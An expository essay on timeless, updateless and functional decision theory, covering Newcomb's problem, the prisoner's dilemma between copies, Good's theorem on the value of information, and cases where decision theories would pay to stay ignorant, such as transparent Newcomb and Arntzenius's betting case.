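# Timeless and updateless decision theory in cases where ignorance seems to help

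## What do timeless and updateless decision theory recommend, and how do they treat the prisoner's dilemma?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. The usual method represents the agent's beliefs as probabilities and its aims as utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome would be. The agent then takes the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities. Most philosophers accept this method but disagree about which probabilities to use, because a choice causes some things and is evidence about others.

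Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two attempts to settle that disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed TDT and summarised it in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the web forum LessWrong. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, began UDT on the same forum with *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which two selfish players seem bound to harm each other. Both theories are best known for claiming that if the players are similar enough, each has a selfish reason to cooperate, even in a single round.

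Sometimes a person or group does better by not knowing something. The theories also bear on the less familiar question of whether an agent who chooses by TDT or UDT could learn the fact and still get the benefit of ignorance. The answer depends on exactly what the theories recommend. Both grew out of Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is closed and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor forecast the agent's choice. It put the million into box B if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty. Nothing the agent does now can change the contents. *Characterising Decision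 Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes a predictor whose past forecasts were correct 99% of the time.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT) the agent takes the act that would be the best news. For each act *a* it computes

Σₒ U(o) · P(o | a)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, U(o) is the utility of an outcome and P(o | a) is its probability given that the agent performs *a*. With dollars as utilities, taking only box B comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both comes to 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. The EDT agent leaves the thousand behind, and would do so with any predictor whose accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

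Under causal decision theory (CDT) the agent takes the act whose effects have the highest expected value. The formula looks almost the same:

Σₒ U(o) · P(o | do(a))

Here do(a) stands for an intervention that sets the act to *a* from outside the situation, so that only the act's effects can change. The contents of box B are not among those effects. If *q* is the probability that the million is already there, box B alone is worth *q* × $1,000,000 in expectation. Both boxes together are worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so the CDT agent takes both.

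EDT agents nearly always become millionaires in this game and CDT agents almost never do, which EDT's supporters count in its favour. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended CDT in 1978, answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and richly rewards predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but we can't infer from this what is rational.

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, grants that such rigged games are possible. A superintelligence could reward people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and that would not show that choosing alphabetically is rational. But he thinks Newcomb's problem is different, because the predictor is indifferent to how the agent reasons. Anyone who would take only box B finds it full, however they reached that decision. He calls such a problem decision-determined, meaning that the payoff depends only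 on which decision the agent makes or would make. It is also awkward for CDT that an agent who follows it, and hears of the game before the prediction is made, has every reason to bind itself to taking one box, since doing so at that point causes the million to appear. James Joyce, another defender of CDT, does not deny this, but he holds that a two-boxer can sensibly wish she were the one-boxing type and still be right to take both boxes, given the type she is.

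EDT also handles some cases badly. In Yudkowsky's version of one such case, a gene makes its carriers prone to deadly throat abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, while the gum itself gives some protection. Among carriers, 89% of chewers die, compared with 99% of non-chewers. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing lowers the risk in both groups, but chewers die far more often overall because most of them carry the gene. An EDT agent that doesn't know whether it has the gene therefore avoids gum, because chewing would be evidence that it does. According to the "tickle defence", the agent's urge to chew already provides that evidence, so chewing adds none. But those who make this argument usually think it also leads to taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky wanted a rule that recommends both taking one box and chewing the gum.

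### A choice as the output of a computation

Yudkowsky begins with two pocket calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987. Suppose that somebody has examined every part of both machines but hasn't done the sum, and knows only that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each answer a probability of 50%. No sensible person in her position would give a probability of 25% to Mongolia showing the first number while Neptune shows the second, as she would have to if her two uncertainties were like uncertainties about two separate dice. In Yudkowsky's example, she would refuse to pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if the displays differ in that way.

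In an ordinary causal diagram, once an observer knows the complete starting state of two separate systems, whatever she still doesn't know about one should carry no information about the other. The calculators break this rule because she is still uncertain about the result of a calculation that both perform. Philosophers use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about facts that computation alone could settle. Yudkowsky handles it by adding a node to the diagram for the result of the computation, with an arrow to each display. The node represents what the observer doesn't know, and he says he isn't claiming that numbers physically act on the circuits.

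TDT applies the same treatment to the agent's own decision. Suppose Andy is a person or program whose mind runs on hardware that others can copy exactly. The predictor in Newcomb's problem copies Andy, runs the copy through the whole game, and uses the copy's choice to decide whether to fill box B. An hour later, the original Andy chooses. Pressing the button doesn't affect the box, but his decision will be the result of a computation that has already run inside the predictor. If Andy thinks the box would be empty even if he took it alone, he is imagining that one computation has two different results, as if the same multiplication could give 669,186 in Mongolia and 669,168 on Neptune.

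Yudkowsky's one-sentence summary in the 2009 post begins: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent goes through the possible outputs, asks how the world would go if its computation returned each of them everywhere it runs, and returns the best. As a formula, the sum is

Σₒ U(o) · P(o | do(my computation returns a), what I have observed)

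TDT intervenes on the computation behind the agent's action instead of on the action itself. In Newcomb's problem, "take only box B" is the better output because the copy of the computation inside the predictor returns it too. In the chewing gum problem, no output of Andy's computation changes which genes he carries, so he chews. TDT therefore gives the same answer as EDT about the boxes and the same answer as CDT about the gum.

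One may object that the TDT agent also imagines impossibilities, since its computation is deterministic and all but one of the outputs it considers could never have occurred. Yudkowsky concedes this, but replies that an agent still deciding doesn't yet know which outputs are impossible, whereas the CDT agent imagines a world it can already see is contradictory. This difference is real, but it doesn't provide a general method for working out what would have followed if a computation had returned a different output. TDT depends on such a method in every case it handles.

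### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and Albert Tucker came up with its name and story, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating and confessing as defecting. The following table shows a common choice of payoffs, using points instead of prison terms, with player A's points first in each cell.

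| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If A is a CDT agent that assigns probability *q* to B cooperating, its expected payoff is 3*q* from cooperating and 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q* from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 + *q* whatever the value of *q*, so A defects. If B reasons the same way, each gets 1, when both could have got 3 by cooperating. A defects even if B is its exact copy, because A's act still has no effect on B's.

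Two copies of a TDT agent in identical cells run the same computation on the same inputs, so they return the same answer. This rules out the outcomes with payoffs of 5 and 0, because no output of the shared computation leads to them. The agent therefore chooses between 3 for returning "cooperate" and 1 for returning "defect", and it cooperates even if it doesn't care about its copy. Yudkowsky presents this as a formal version of what Douglas Hofstadter had called superrationality.

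An EDT agent also cooperates with its copy, because its own cooperation is strong evidence that the copy will cooperate. MacDermott and colleagues explain the contrast with CDT using two diagrams for players who share source code. In a physical diagram, the shared code is a common cause, and changing what one player's code compiles into does not affect the other player. In what they call a logical-causal diagram, the change applies wherever the code compiles, so it also affects the twin's move.

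TDT recommends cooperating here only because, with these payoffs, "cooperate" is the best output for all the places where the agent's computation runs. Suppose instead that the lone defector's payoff were 10 rather than 5, and that each copy had a private coin it could weight as it liked. If both cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + 8*p* − 6*p*² points. The best value of *p* is then two thirds, which gives each copy about 3.67 points, more than the 3 from certain cooperation, so TDT copies would randomise. With the original payoffs, each expects 1 + 3*p* − *p*² points, which rises all the way to *p* = 1, so certain cooperation is best.

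### When the other player is not a copy

This argument depends entirely on the link between the two decisions. If A meets a player who will defect for reasons unrelated to A's computation, A gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so a TDT agent defects. It also defects against a player who is certain to cooperate and whose choice is equally unrelated to A's computation, and gets 5.

In intermediate cases, the recommendation depends on how likely the link is. Suppose A assigns probability *s* to the other player running the same computation, and probability *c* to an unrelated player cooperating. The expected payoff is then 3*s* + 3*c*(1 − *s*) for cooperating and *s* + (1 + 4*c*)(1 − *s*) for defecting, so cooperating is better when *s* is greater than (1 + *c*)/(3 + *c*). This threshold is one third if unrelated players always defect and one half if they always cooperate, because A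 gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector.

A can also have reason to cooperate when B is a different kind of agent, provided that B forecasts A's move and cooperates exactly when it expects A to cooperate. A is then in much the same position as Andy with the boxes. If the forecasts are right a fraction *r* of the time, A gets 3*r* on average by cooperating and *r* + 5(1 − *r*) by defecting, so A should cooperate if *r* exceeds five sevenths, or about 71%. The forecast need not come from a full simulation, because a good shortcut is tied to the result as firmly as the full calculation is. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the schoolboy Gauss, who saw that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one.

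A commenter on the 2009 post found a case in which being open to this sort of link is a disadvantage. An organiser enters two TDT programs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament and lets a visitor submit a third program. The TDT programs can read the visitor's program, but neither is told which opponent it will face. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0. If the visitor submits a CDT program, each TDT program calculates that it has an even chance of facing the other TDT program. Its expected payoff is 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and the CDT program gets 6 by defecting. If the visitor had submitted a TDT program instead, that program would have got only 5.

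Yudkowsky replied that the original TDT covers cases in which others respond directly to what the agent does, whereas the players here respond to how one decision depends on another. He also suggested that the TDT programs might do better to defect against everyone whenever the visitor submits a CDT program, so that nobody has a reason to submit one. That raises the question of which side moves first when each adjusts to its forecast of the other, which he listed as an open problem. The commenter's example seems to me a fair objection, though it doesn't affect the case of the two copies.

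The argument is firm for exact copies and good predictors, but it is less clear how far it applies to ordinary people. Two strangers don't run the same program, and Yudkowsky admitted in the same post that he had no complete account of computations that are only loosely correlated. A commenter on Dai's post asked about two AI systems, built by rival programmers, that play one round without seeing each other's code. He thought it reasonable for the programmers to defect, and therefore to build machines that defect, but he could not see how to reconcile this with the new theories.

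### Choosing a policy before looking

TDT, as described so far, keeps the conventional step of updating on observations, which UDT drops. Before weighing its options, a TDT agent discards the possibilities that its observations rule out and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

To see what takes its place, it helps to separate an act from a policy. An act is one thing done on one occasion. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. Someone who will hear a forecast of either "rain" or "dry", and can either carry an umbrella or leave it at home, has two acts to choose from but four policies, such as "carry it on hearing 'rain', leave it on hearing 'dry'". Under UDT the agent picks the policy π that maximises

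Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

and then does what π prescribes for the observation it has in fact made. The sum runs over possible worlds *w*. U(w, π) is how well things go in world *w* for an agent with policy π. P is the prior, meaning the probabilities the agent held before it observed anything, and those probabilities stay in the formula however much the agent has since learned.

Dai described the agent as a program that receives a string of data, containing all its memories and perceptions, and returns a string as its decision. The agent has a list of programs that might be the universe. It works out how each would run if its own code returned a given answer to the data, then returns the answer with the highest expected utility over the whole list. It never removes programs from the list because of what it has seen. In Dai's first version, the agent chose only its answer to the data it received.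 Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines the theory in the now-usual way, with the agent choosing a whole mapping from inputs to actions. The change matters when actions for different inputs must be coordinated. For example, if two copies of an agent see different numbers on the wall and win a prize only by pressing different buttons, they need a rule that covers both numbers.

An agent that never updates can still learn from what it observes. If how well things go in each possible world depends only on what the agent does in that world, the sum in the formula splits into separate pieces, one for each observation. The policy's instruction for "rain" then appears only in the piece made up of worlds where the forecast is "rain". The best instruction for that piece is the act the agent would choose after updating on "rain", because rescaling the probabilities multiplies the value of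 every option by the same number. Dai illustrates this with an urn of five red and five white balls, from which the agent must predict each draw. The policy with the best average score gives red a probability of one half at first, four ninths after one red ball and three eighths after two, just as ordinary updating would.

The split fails when the payoff in one world depends on what the agent would have done after an observation it makes only in another. Suppose that in a world where the forecast is "dry", somebody has read the agent's policy and treats the agent according to what that policy prescribes for "rain". The instruction for "rain" then appears in two pieces of the sum. An agent that updates on hearing "rain" ignores one of them, while an agent that chose its policy by the prior has counted both. Dai's first example, known as counterfactual mugging, has this form, since an agent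 that would pay $100 if a coin landed one way receives $10,000 if it lands the other. According to Arbital, an updating version of TDT suits problems in which the payoff depends on how the agent behaves given the inputs it actually got, and UDT suits problems in which the payoff depends on how the agent would behave given any input.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares later restated this family of theories for academic philosophers as functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent asks how it would like every instance of its decision function to behave. MacDermott and colleagues split FDT into two separable components. One is the logical notion of causation, by which an agent's choice determines the output of every copy. The other is updatelessness, which means choosing a rule instead of an act, without conditioning on observations. They note that FDT in its original form selects only the act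 for the present observation, still without updating, but for simplicity they treat it as selecting the whole rule.

They also point out that nobody has a formal theory of logical causation, which is probably the weakest point of this family of decision theories. Without one, nobody can say, even in principle, how an agent would learn from observation and experiment what its choice logically controls. Dai's version has the same gap, which he left to what he called a "mathematical intuition subroutine". In cases involving exact copies, the answer is clear enough without a theory.

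Taking the components apart makes it possible to ask which of them is responsible for cooperation between copies. MacDermott and colleagues work out what six combinations recommend:

| How the agent evaluates options | Newcomb's problem, closed box | Prisoner's dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | cooperate |
| EDT, updateless | one box | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | defect |
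| CDT, updateless | one box | defect |
| FDT, with updating | one box | cooperate |
| FDT | one box | cooperate |

In the last column, updatelessness changes nothing. A CDT agent defects against its twin whether it chooses an act or a whole policy, because on a physical view of causation its policy affects the twin no more than its act does. Choosing a policy does make the CDT agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, where the forecast depends on the policy. The agents with a logical view of causation cooperate either way. MacDermott and colleagues note that the same holds for the twin version of any game in which each player makes one choice without observing anything first. When there is nothing to observe, a policy is just an act, and the prior is the only set of probabilities the agent has.

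The best-known success of these theories therefore does not depend on updatelessness, and it is not evidence that an agent can learn a fact and still act as well as if it had not. For an agent that already treats its choice as the output of a computation, updating first and choosing a policy first can lead to different actions only when information arrives before the choice, such as a forecast, a test result, or a look inside the box. The value of information, which is the difference that learning a fact makes to the agent's expected payoff, can also be negative only in these cases.

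## When can knowing more leave someone worse off?

The standard answer is that free information never leaves a single agent worse off when no one else is involved. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a three-page note in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should look for more evidence, given that a probability based on a little evidence is just as correct, relative to that evidence, as one based on a lot. Good replied that someone who looks first can expect to decide better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, names as forerunners Hosiasson, in a 1931 paper, and Frank Ramsey, in a note he never published.

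Good's proof depends on several assumptions. Learning a fact can have negative value only if at least one of them fails, so examining each assumption is a way to find situations in which ignorance might help.

### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose between two acts. The safe act yields 5. The risky act yields 10 in a good state and 0 in a bad one, and the agent thinks the two states are equally likely. If it chooses now, it expects 5 from either act. If it can find out the state first, it will take the risky act in the good state and the safe act in the bad one, so it expects ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5. The value of information is the difference, 2.5.

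The same comparison can be made between policies. There are four:

| Policy | Payoff in good state | Payoff in bad state | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in both states | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Risky in both states | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Risky in the good state, safe in the bad | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Safe in the good state, risky in the bad | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |

An agent that doesn't know which of the two states holds can follow only the policies that prescribe the same act in both. Learning the state adds two policies and removes none, so the agent's best option can't get worse. The statistician L. J. Savage made the same point in the 1950s, in a passage that Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation".

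The general proof takes only a few lines. Let *e* stand for any of the things the agent might learn, exactly one of which is true. Let V(a, e) be the expected utility of act *a* once the agent has learned *e* and updated on it:

V(a, e) = Σₛ P(s | e) · U(a, s)

Here *s* runs over the states of the world, and U(a, s) is the utility of doing *a* in state *s*. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for every *e*, so the best it can expect is

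maxₐ Σₑ P(e) · V(a, e)

An agent that learns first can pick a different act for each *e*, and expects

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ V(a, e)

Let *a\** be the best act for the uninformed agent. For every *e*, the best act given *e* is at least as good as *a\**, so maxₐ V(a, e) ≥ V(a\*, e). Multiplying both sides by P(e) and summing over *e* gives the theorem. The two expectations are equal only if *a\** is still a best act whatever the agent might learn, in which case the information is irrelevant to the choice.

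Imperfect information can still be worth having. Suppose the agent hears a forecast that is right 80% of the time in either state. After a favourable forecast, the risky act has an expected value of 8. After an unfavourable one, it has an expected value of 2, so the agent takes the safe 5 instead. The agent's overall expectation is ½ × 8 + ½ × 5 = 6.5. One time in ten, the forecast will be favourable when the state is bad, and the agent will get 0 when it could have had 5. This is consistent with Good's theorem, which concerns only what the agent can expect before it looks.

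A graph also shows the result. If *p* is the agent's probability for the good state, the best it can expect is the larger of 5 and 10*p*, which plots as a flat line up to *p* = 0.5 and a rising line after that. The forecast will move *p* from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. The average height of the graph at those two points is 6.5, while its height at 0.5 is only 5. A graph that bends upwards always has this property. Ramsey drew such a graph in the 1920s, as Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge*. Skyrms uses the argument to show that the result holds even if the agent can't put what it learns into words, as long as its present probabilities equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later.

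In this example TDT and UDT give the same advice as the older theories, because the payoff in each state depends only on what the agent does in that state.

### What Good took for granted

Good assumed that the information is free and that learning it changes neither the agent's available acts nor their payoffs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who prefers a crime novel to a biography, but would prefer the biography after reading a summary that reveals the villain. Knowledge can also be distressing. In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues discuss people with one parent who carries the mutation for Huntington's disease. Such a person has a 50% chance of carrying it too, and may find it easier to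 live with that uncertainty than to risk learning that they have the mutation. A decision theory is little help in these cases. For example, no policy for choosing between the books can restore the novel's suspense.

The theorem also requires that the states do not depend on what the agent does or on whether it looks. Skyrms argued that the theorem holds for CDT but fails for EDT, whose followers would refuse a free look inside Newcomb's closed box. Schwarz disagrees about CDT and offers two counterexamples, both involving a prediction.

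In one such case, an agent will choose between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining, which has nothing to do with the money. If a reliable predictor expected the agent to look, the black box holds $1 and the white box is empty. If the predictor expected it not to look, the white box holds $2 and the black box is empty. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth an expected $1. If it does look, it will infer that the predictor expected this and take the black box. Looking doesn't change what is in the boxes, so before deciding whether to look, a CDT agent values looking and then taking the black box at half of $1, or 50 cents. It therefore does better not to look.

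In Schwarz's other example, a psychologist has worked out which box the agent would take if it had no evidence about where the money was, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw her do it offers the agent a note that names a box and is 90% likely to be right. If the agent doesn't read the note, it takes the box with the money and gets $1. If it reads the note, it will follow it and can expect only 90 cents.

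Choosing a policy in advance would help with the note but not with the window. An agent that commits to the black box regardless of what is written in the note can read it and still get its dollar. But the predictor in the window case responds to whether it expects the agent to look. An agent it correctly expects to look can get at most $1, whatever the agent does afterwards, while one it correctly considers unlikely to look can get $2.

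These cases seem to count against the theorem only if "the states do not depend on the act" means that the act doesn't cause them. Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* requires acts to be independent of states both causally and probabilistically. To cover the window case, the same condition must apply to the act of looking, which is evidence about the boxes but doesn't affect them. The proof then holds, but it no longer covers an agent whose choices somebody has predicted.

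Good also assumed that the agent will update correctly on what it learns and then choose the best act. Skyrms points out that the agent must be certain of this in advance. He imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from every observation and then picks the worst act available. In the example with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, this person would play safe in the good state and take the risk in the bad one. They could expect 2.5 if they learned the state first, but 5 if they chose now. Ulysses had a related problem. He knew that the sirens' song would make him stop believing the rocks were dangerous, without making them any safer. His present opinion about the rocks was therefore not an average of the opinions he expected to hold, and he was wise to have himself tied up.

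The final condition is that nobody else reacts to the agent's learning. Wheeler discusses a game by the economist Martin Osborne that shows how much this matters. In one numerical version, two players, Row and Column, move at the same time. Row chooses to be cautious or trusting, while Column either plays plainly or gambles on which of two equally likely states is true. Being cautious always pays Row 1, while being trusting pays Row 2 if Column plays plainly and 0 if Column gambles. Plain play pays Column 2 if Row is trusting and 0.5 if Row is cautious. A correct gamble pays Column 3 if Row is trusting and 0.75 if Row is cautious, and a wrong gamble pays nothing.

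If neither player knows the state, a gamble has an expected value to Column of 1.5 when Row is trusting and 0.375 when Row is cautious, which is less than plain play gives in either case. Column therefore plays plainly, Row can safely trust Column, and each gets 2. If Column learns the state and Row knows this, a correct gamble beats plain play whatever Row does, so Row expects a gamble and is cautious. Column then gets 0.75 and Row gets 1. If Column had learned the state in secret, Row would still have been trusting and Column would have got 3. Column is worse off because Row knows that Column is informed and that an informed Column would gamble.

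### Five ways in which ignorance can help

If the information is free in Good's sense, dropping the other assumptions leads to five kinds of case:

- The agent's later self would use the fact badly by the agent's own earlier lights, even if it updates correctly.
- Other players respond to the agent's being informed, as Row does, or as a blackmailer does who threatens only people who will hear the threat.
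- Public knowledge removes a trade that depended on shared uncertainty, such as insurance against a loss that nobody could yet foresee, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect.
- Other people blame or punish someone for having known, when they would have excused the same act done in ignorance.
- The agent computes so much that it spoils a prediction from which it would have benefited.

Trouble with a later self arises when Good's assumption about choosing well fails because the later choice, though best given what the agent then knows, is not the one the agent would have wanted beforehand. Responses by other players, lost trades and blame all arise because somebody reacts to the agent's knowledge. A spoiled prediction breaks the assumption that the states are independent of the agent's choices, since what others have predicted is part of the state. These problems can overlap, as in Osborne's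 game, where Column might want to promise plain play but be unable to trust its later self to keep the promise.

Trimmer and colleagues instead classify deliberate ignorance by its motive. They distinguish people who would rather not know a fact from people who would rather not use it, perhaps because they lack self-control. Another class is strategic ignorance, in which acquiring information sends a signal to others. They also discuss models of whole populations, but found few. Their scheme is better for explaining behaviour, since it easily accommodates the crime novel and the genetic test. But it groups Osborne's game with cases in which people punish knowledge itself. We need to separate them here, because an agent that learns a fact may be able to change what it would do with the fact, but it can't change whether it learned it.

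### Failures without prediction or strategy

Wheeler thinks Good's theorem can fail for a person deciding alone, though he says many people still believe it fails only in games. The literature contains several exceptions in which nobody predicts the agent or responds to it. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) credit Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld with showing that the theorem can fail for agents with imprecise probabilities and for agents whose prior is not countably additive. Neth adds a third exception, for agents who doubt their own updating.

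Imprecise probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers. Wheeler says he would pay up to 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 euros if Germany wins the next football World Cup, but if he owned the ticket, he might not sell it for less than 90. Between those prices he would neither buy nor sell. An agent with imprecise probabilities can become less sure about a question no matter what it observes, which statisticians call dilation.

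*When Ignorance is Bliss* (Grünwald and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of a doctor who must decide whether a patient has flu or tuberculosis. The doctor knows how common each disease is, then learns the patient's address, which may be related to the disease in some unknown way. Suppose that a third of patients have tuberculosis and that all mistakes are equally bad. Without the address, the doctor diagnoses flu and is wrong a third of the time. With the address, the probability of tuberculosis could be anything from 0 to 1, since for all the doctor knows, everyone in that district has it or nobody does. A doctor who wants the best result in the worst case will now toss a coin, whatever the address, and be wrong half the time.

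The seriousness of the example depends on the rule of preparing for the worst case. Seidenfeld rejects that rule, and Grünwald and Halpern themselves are not sure it is right. A doctor who held a single probability for each combination of address and disease would never be in this position.

Countable additivity is the rule that the probability that one of several mutually exclusive possibilities is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities, even when there are infinitely many of them, one for each whole number. Some theorists require this only for finite lists, which lets them allow two whole numbers to be picked independently, with every number equally likely. Someone who sees that the first number is 4,000 will be certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many whole numbers are 4,000 or less. They would be just as certain after seeing any other number. Yet before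 looking, they might think the second number has an even chance of being larger. They would then value a bet that wins 1 if the second number is larger and loses 2 if it isn't at −0.5, and turn it down. But they know that they will accept the bet once they see the first number, whatever it is, so they should prefer not to look.

Neth's exception requires only ordinary probabilities. Ann, the agent in his examples, can bet or decline to bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she doesn't know, and may watch the first toss before she chooses. If the first toss lands heads, the probability of heads on the second rises to two thirds, and the same goes for tails. A modest bet wins or loses $1, so betting on the side that came up is worth ⅔ − ⅓ = ⅓ of a dollar on average. A reckless bet on that side wins $2 or loses $10, so it is worth ⅔ × 2 − ⅓ × 10 = −2 dollars on average. If she doesn't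 watch the first toss, the best she can expect is 0.

Ann thinks there is a probability ε that the first toss will make her overconfident enough to place the reckless bet. Watching is then worth ⅓(1 − ε) − 2ε, which is negative if ε is greater than one seventh. (Neth has the overconfident Ann give a probability of 90% to the same side coming up again. At exactly 90% the two bets would look equally good to her, so the example needs a slightly higher figure.) A small doubt about her own reasoning can be enough to make the information unwelcome, even if she never makes the mistake. Neth argues that such doubt is reasonable for anyone who knows how often people misjudge evidence, and suggests that it may explain why some people avoid medical tests or try not to check their investments every day.

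Dai dropped updating because the payoff in one possible world can depend on what the agent would do in another. None of these problems has that dependence, so updateless policies aren't designed to solve them. The patient's disease, the random numbers and the coin are the same however the agent would have responded to other evidence.

Choosing a policy first would still help in some cases. A doctor who applied the worst-case rule to policies would choose to diagnose flu whatever the address, and could then learn the address without harm. Someone who judged policies by their prior would refuse the bet on the two numbers both before and after looking. But the doctor's result depends partly on the worst-case rule. UDT as Dai and Arbital define it averages over a single prior, so it doesn't determine which policy to choose when the agent has a set of priors that rank the policies differently.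 In the case of the two numbers, the more obvious remedy is a better prior.

Ann's problem is harder to solve in this way. A policy tells her what to do after each observation, but she doubts whether she will do it. If she could give her money to a friend with instructions to place the modest bet on whichever side came up, she could watch the first toss and expect to gain a third of a dollar. That arrangement would work equally well for a follower of CDT.

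## Which decision theories would pay not to know?

Transparent Newcomb is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees inside both boxes before choosing. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if it expects that the agent would take only box B after seeing the million. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, trace the variant to Gibbard and Harper.

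### The price of a blindfold

An EDT agent that sees $1,000,000 in box B can learn nothing more about the box from its own choice. Taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 and taking only box B pays $1,000,000, so it takes both. It would also take both if it saw that box B was empty. A perfect predictor foresees this and leaves box B empty, so the agent gets $1,000.

If the same agent puts on a blindfold before it enters the room, and the predictor knows that it will, the agent faces the ordinary problem with a closed box. Taking only box B is then the best news, so the agent does that and leaves with $1,000,000. Before entering, it would pay up to $999,000 for the blindfold. A CDT agent would pay nothing for it, because it takes both boxes and gets $1,000 with or without a blindfold.

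A UDT agent uses its prior probabilities to compare policies. If its policy is to leave the thousand when it sees the million, the predictor fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000. If its policy is to take both, it gets $1,000. It therefore looks, sees the million and leaves the thousand. FDT recommends the same choice, according to *Why ain'cha rich?*, which discusses whether the agents who end up richer are more rational.

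It is less clear what the original TDT recommends, because the theory combines Yudkowsky's logical view of what a choice controls with ordinary updating. Suppose the predictor errs 1% of the time and the agent sees a full box. The TDT formula conditions on this observation, so the million is there whichever answer the agent's computation returns, and taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Read literally, then, TDT recommends taking both. (If the predictor is perfect, the formula fails because it must evaluate taking both boxes after seeing a full one, which has zero probability.) On a more generous reading, the agent recalculates what the predictor would have put in the box for each answer it might return. That agent leaves the thousand, but only because it no longer treats the contents of box B as settled by what it sees.

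With a perfect predictor, or one that almost never errs in the case of TDT, the results are as follows:

| Theory | Choice on seeing the million | Payoff with the boxes in view | Payoff when blindfolded | Most it would pay for the blindfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | nothing |
| EDT | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
| TDT, read literally | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $999,000 |
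| UDT and FDT | box B only | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | nothing |

A less reliable predictor makes looking slightly useful to a UDT agent. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the best policy is to take only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. This averages $990,010, while a blindfolded agent averages $990,000, so looking is worth $10. An EDT agent averages $11,000 if it sees the boxes and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it would still pay up to $979,000 not to see them.

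Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, discuss a similar case, in which the experimenters will reveal what is in box B unless the agent pays them $1. An EDT agent pays, but they don't think this counts heavily against EDT, because the agent expects its later self to choose badly by its present standards. It would rather commit now to taking one box, but if it can't, staying ignorant is worth a dollar. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that an EDT agent can explain why its view changes when it looks, since its commitment is evidence about the box's contents only before then. These replies make the payment easier to understand, though a UDT agent gets the same million without paying.

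Defenders of CDT deny that an agent's winnings show whether it is rational, as they do in the original Newcomb problem. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow argues that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth it creates in the long run, not the wealth it has. No choice an agent makes in front of the boxes creates the million.

### True information and bad bets

Frank Arntzenius devised a case in which EDT agents lose money although nobody rewards or punishes them for how they choose. An agent must bet on a baseball game between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of these games. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. With no further information, the Yankees bet is worth 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 on average, and the Red Sox bet is worth −$0.70.

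Just before the agent bets, a reliable forecaster announces whether it will win its bet, without saying which team will win the game. If the forecast is "win", an EDT agent compares winning $2 on the Red Sox with winning $1 on the Yankees, and bets on the Red Sox. If the forecast is "lose", it compares losing $1 on the Red Sox with losing $2 on the Yankees, and again bets on the Red Sox. It therefore loses 70 cents a game on average. It should be willing to pay up to $1.40 a game to keep the forecaster quiet.

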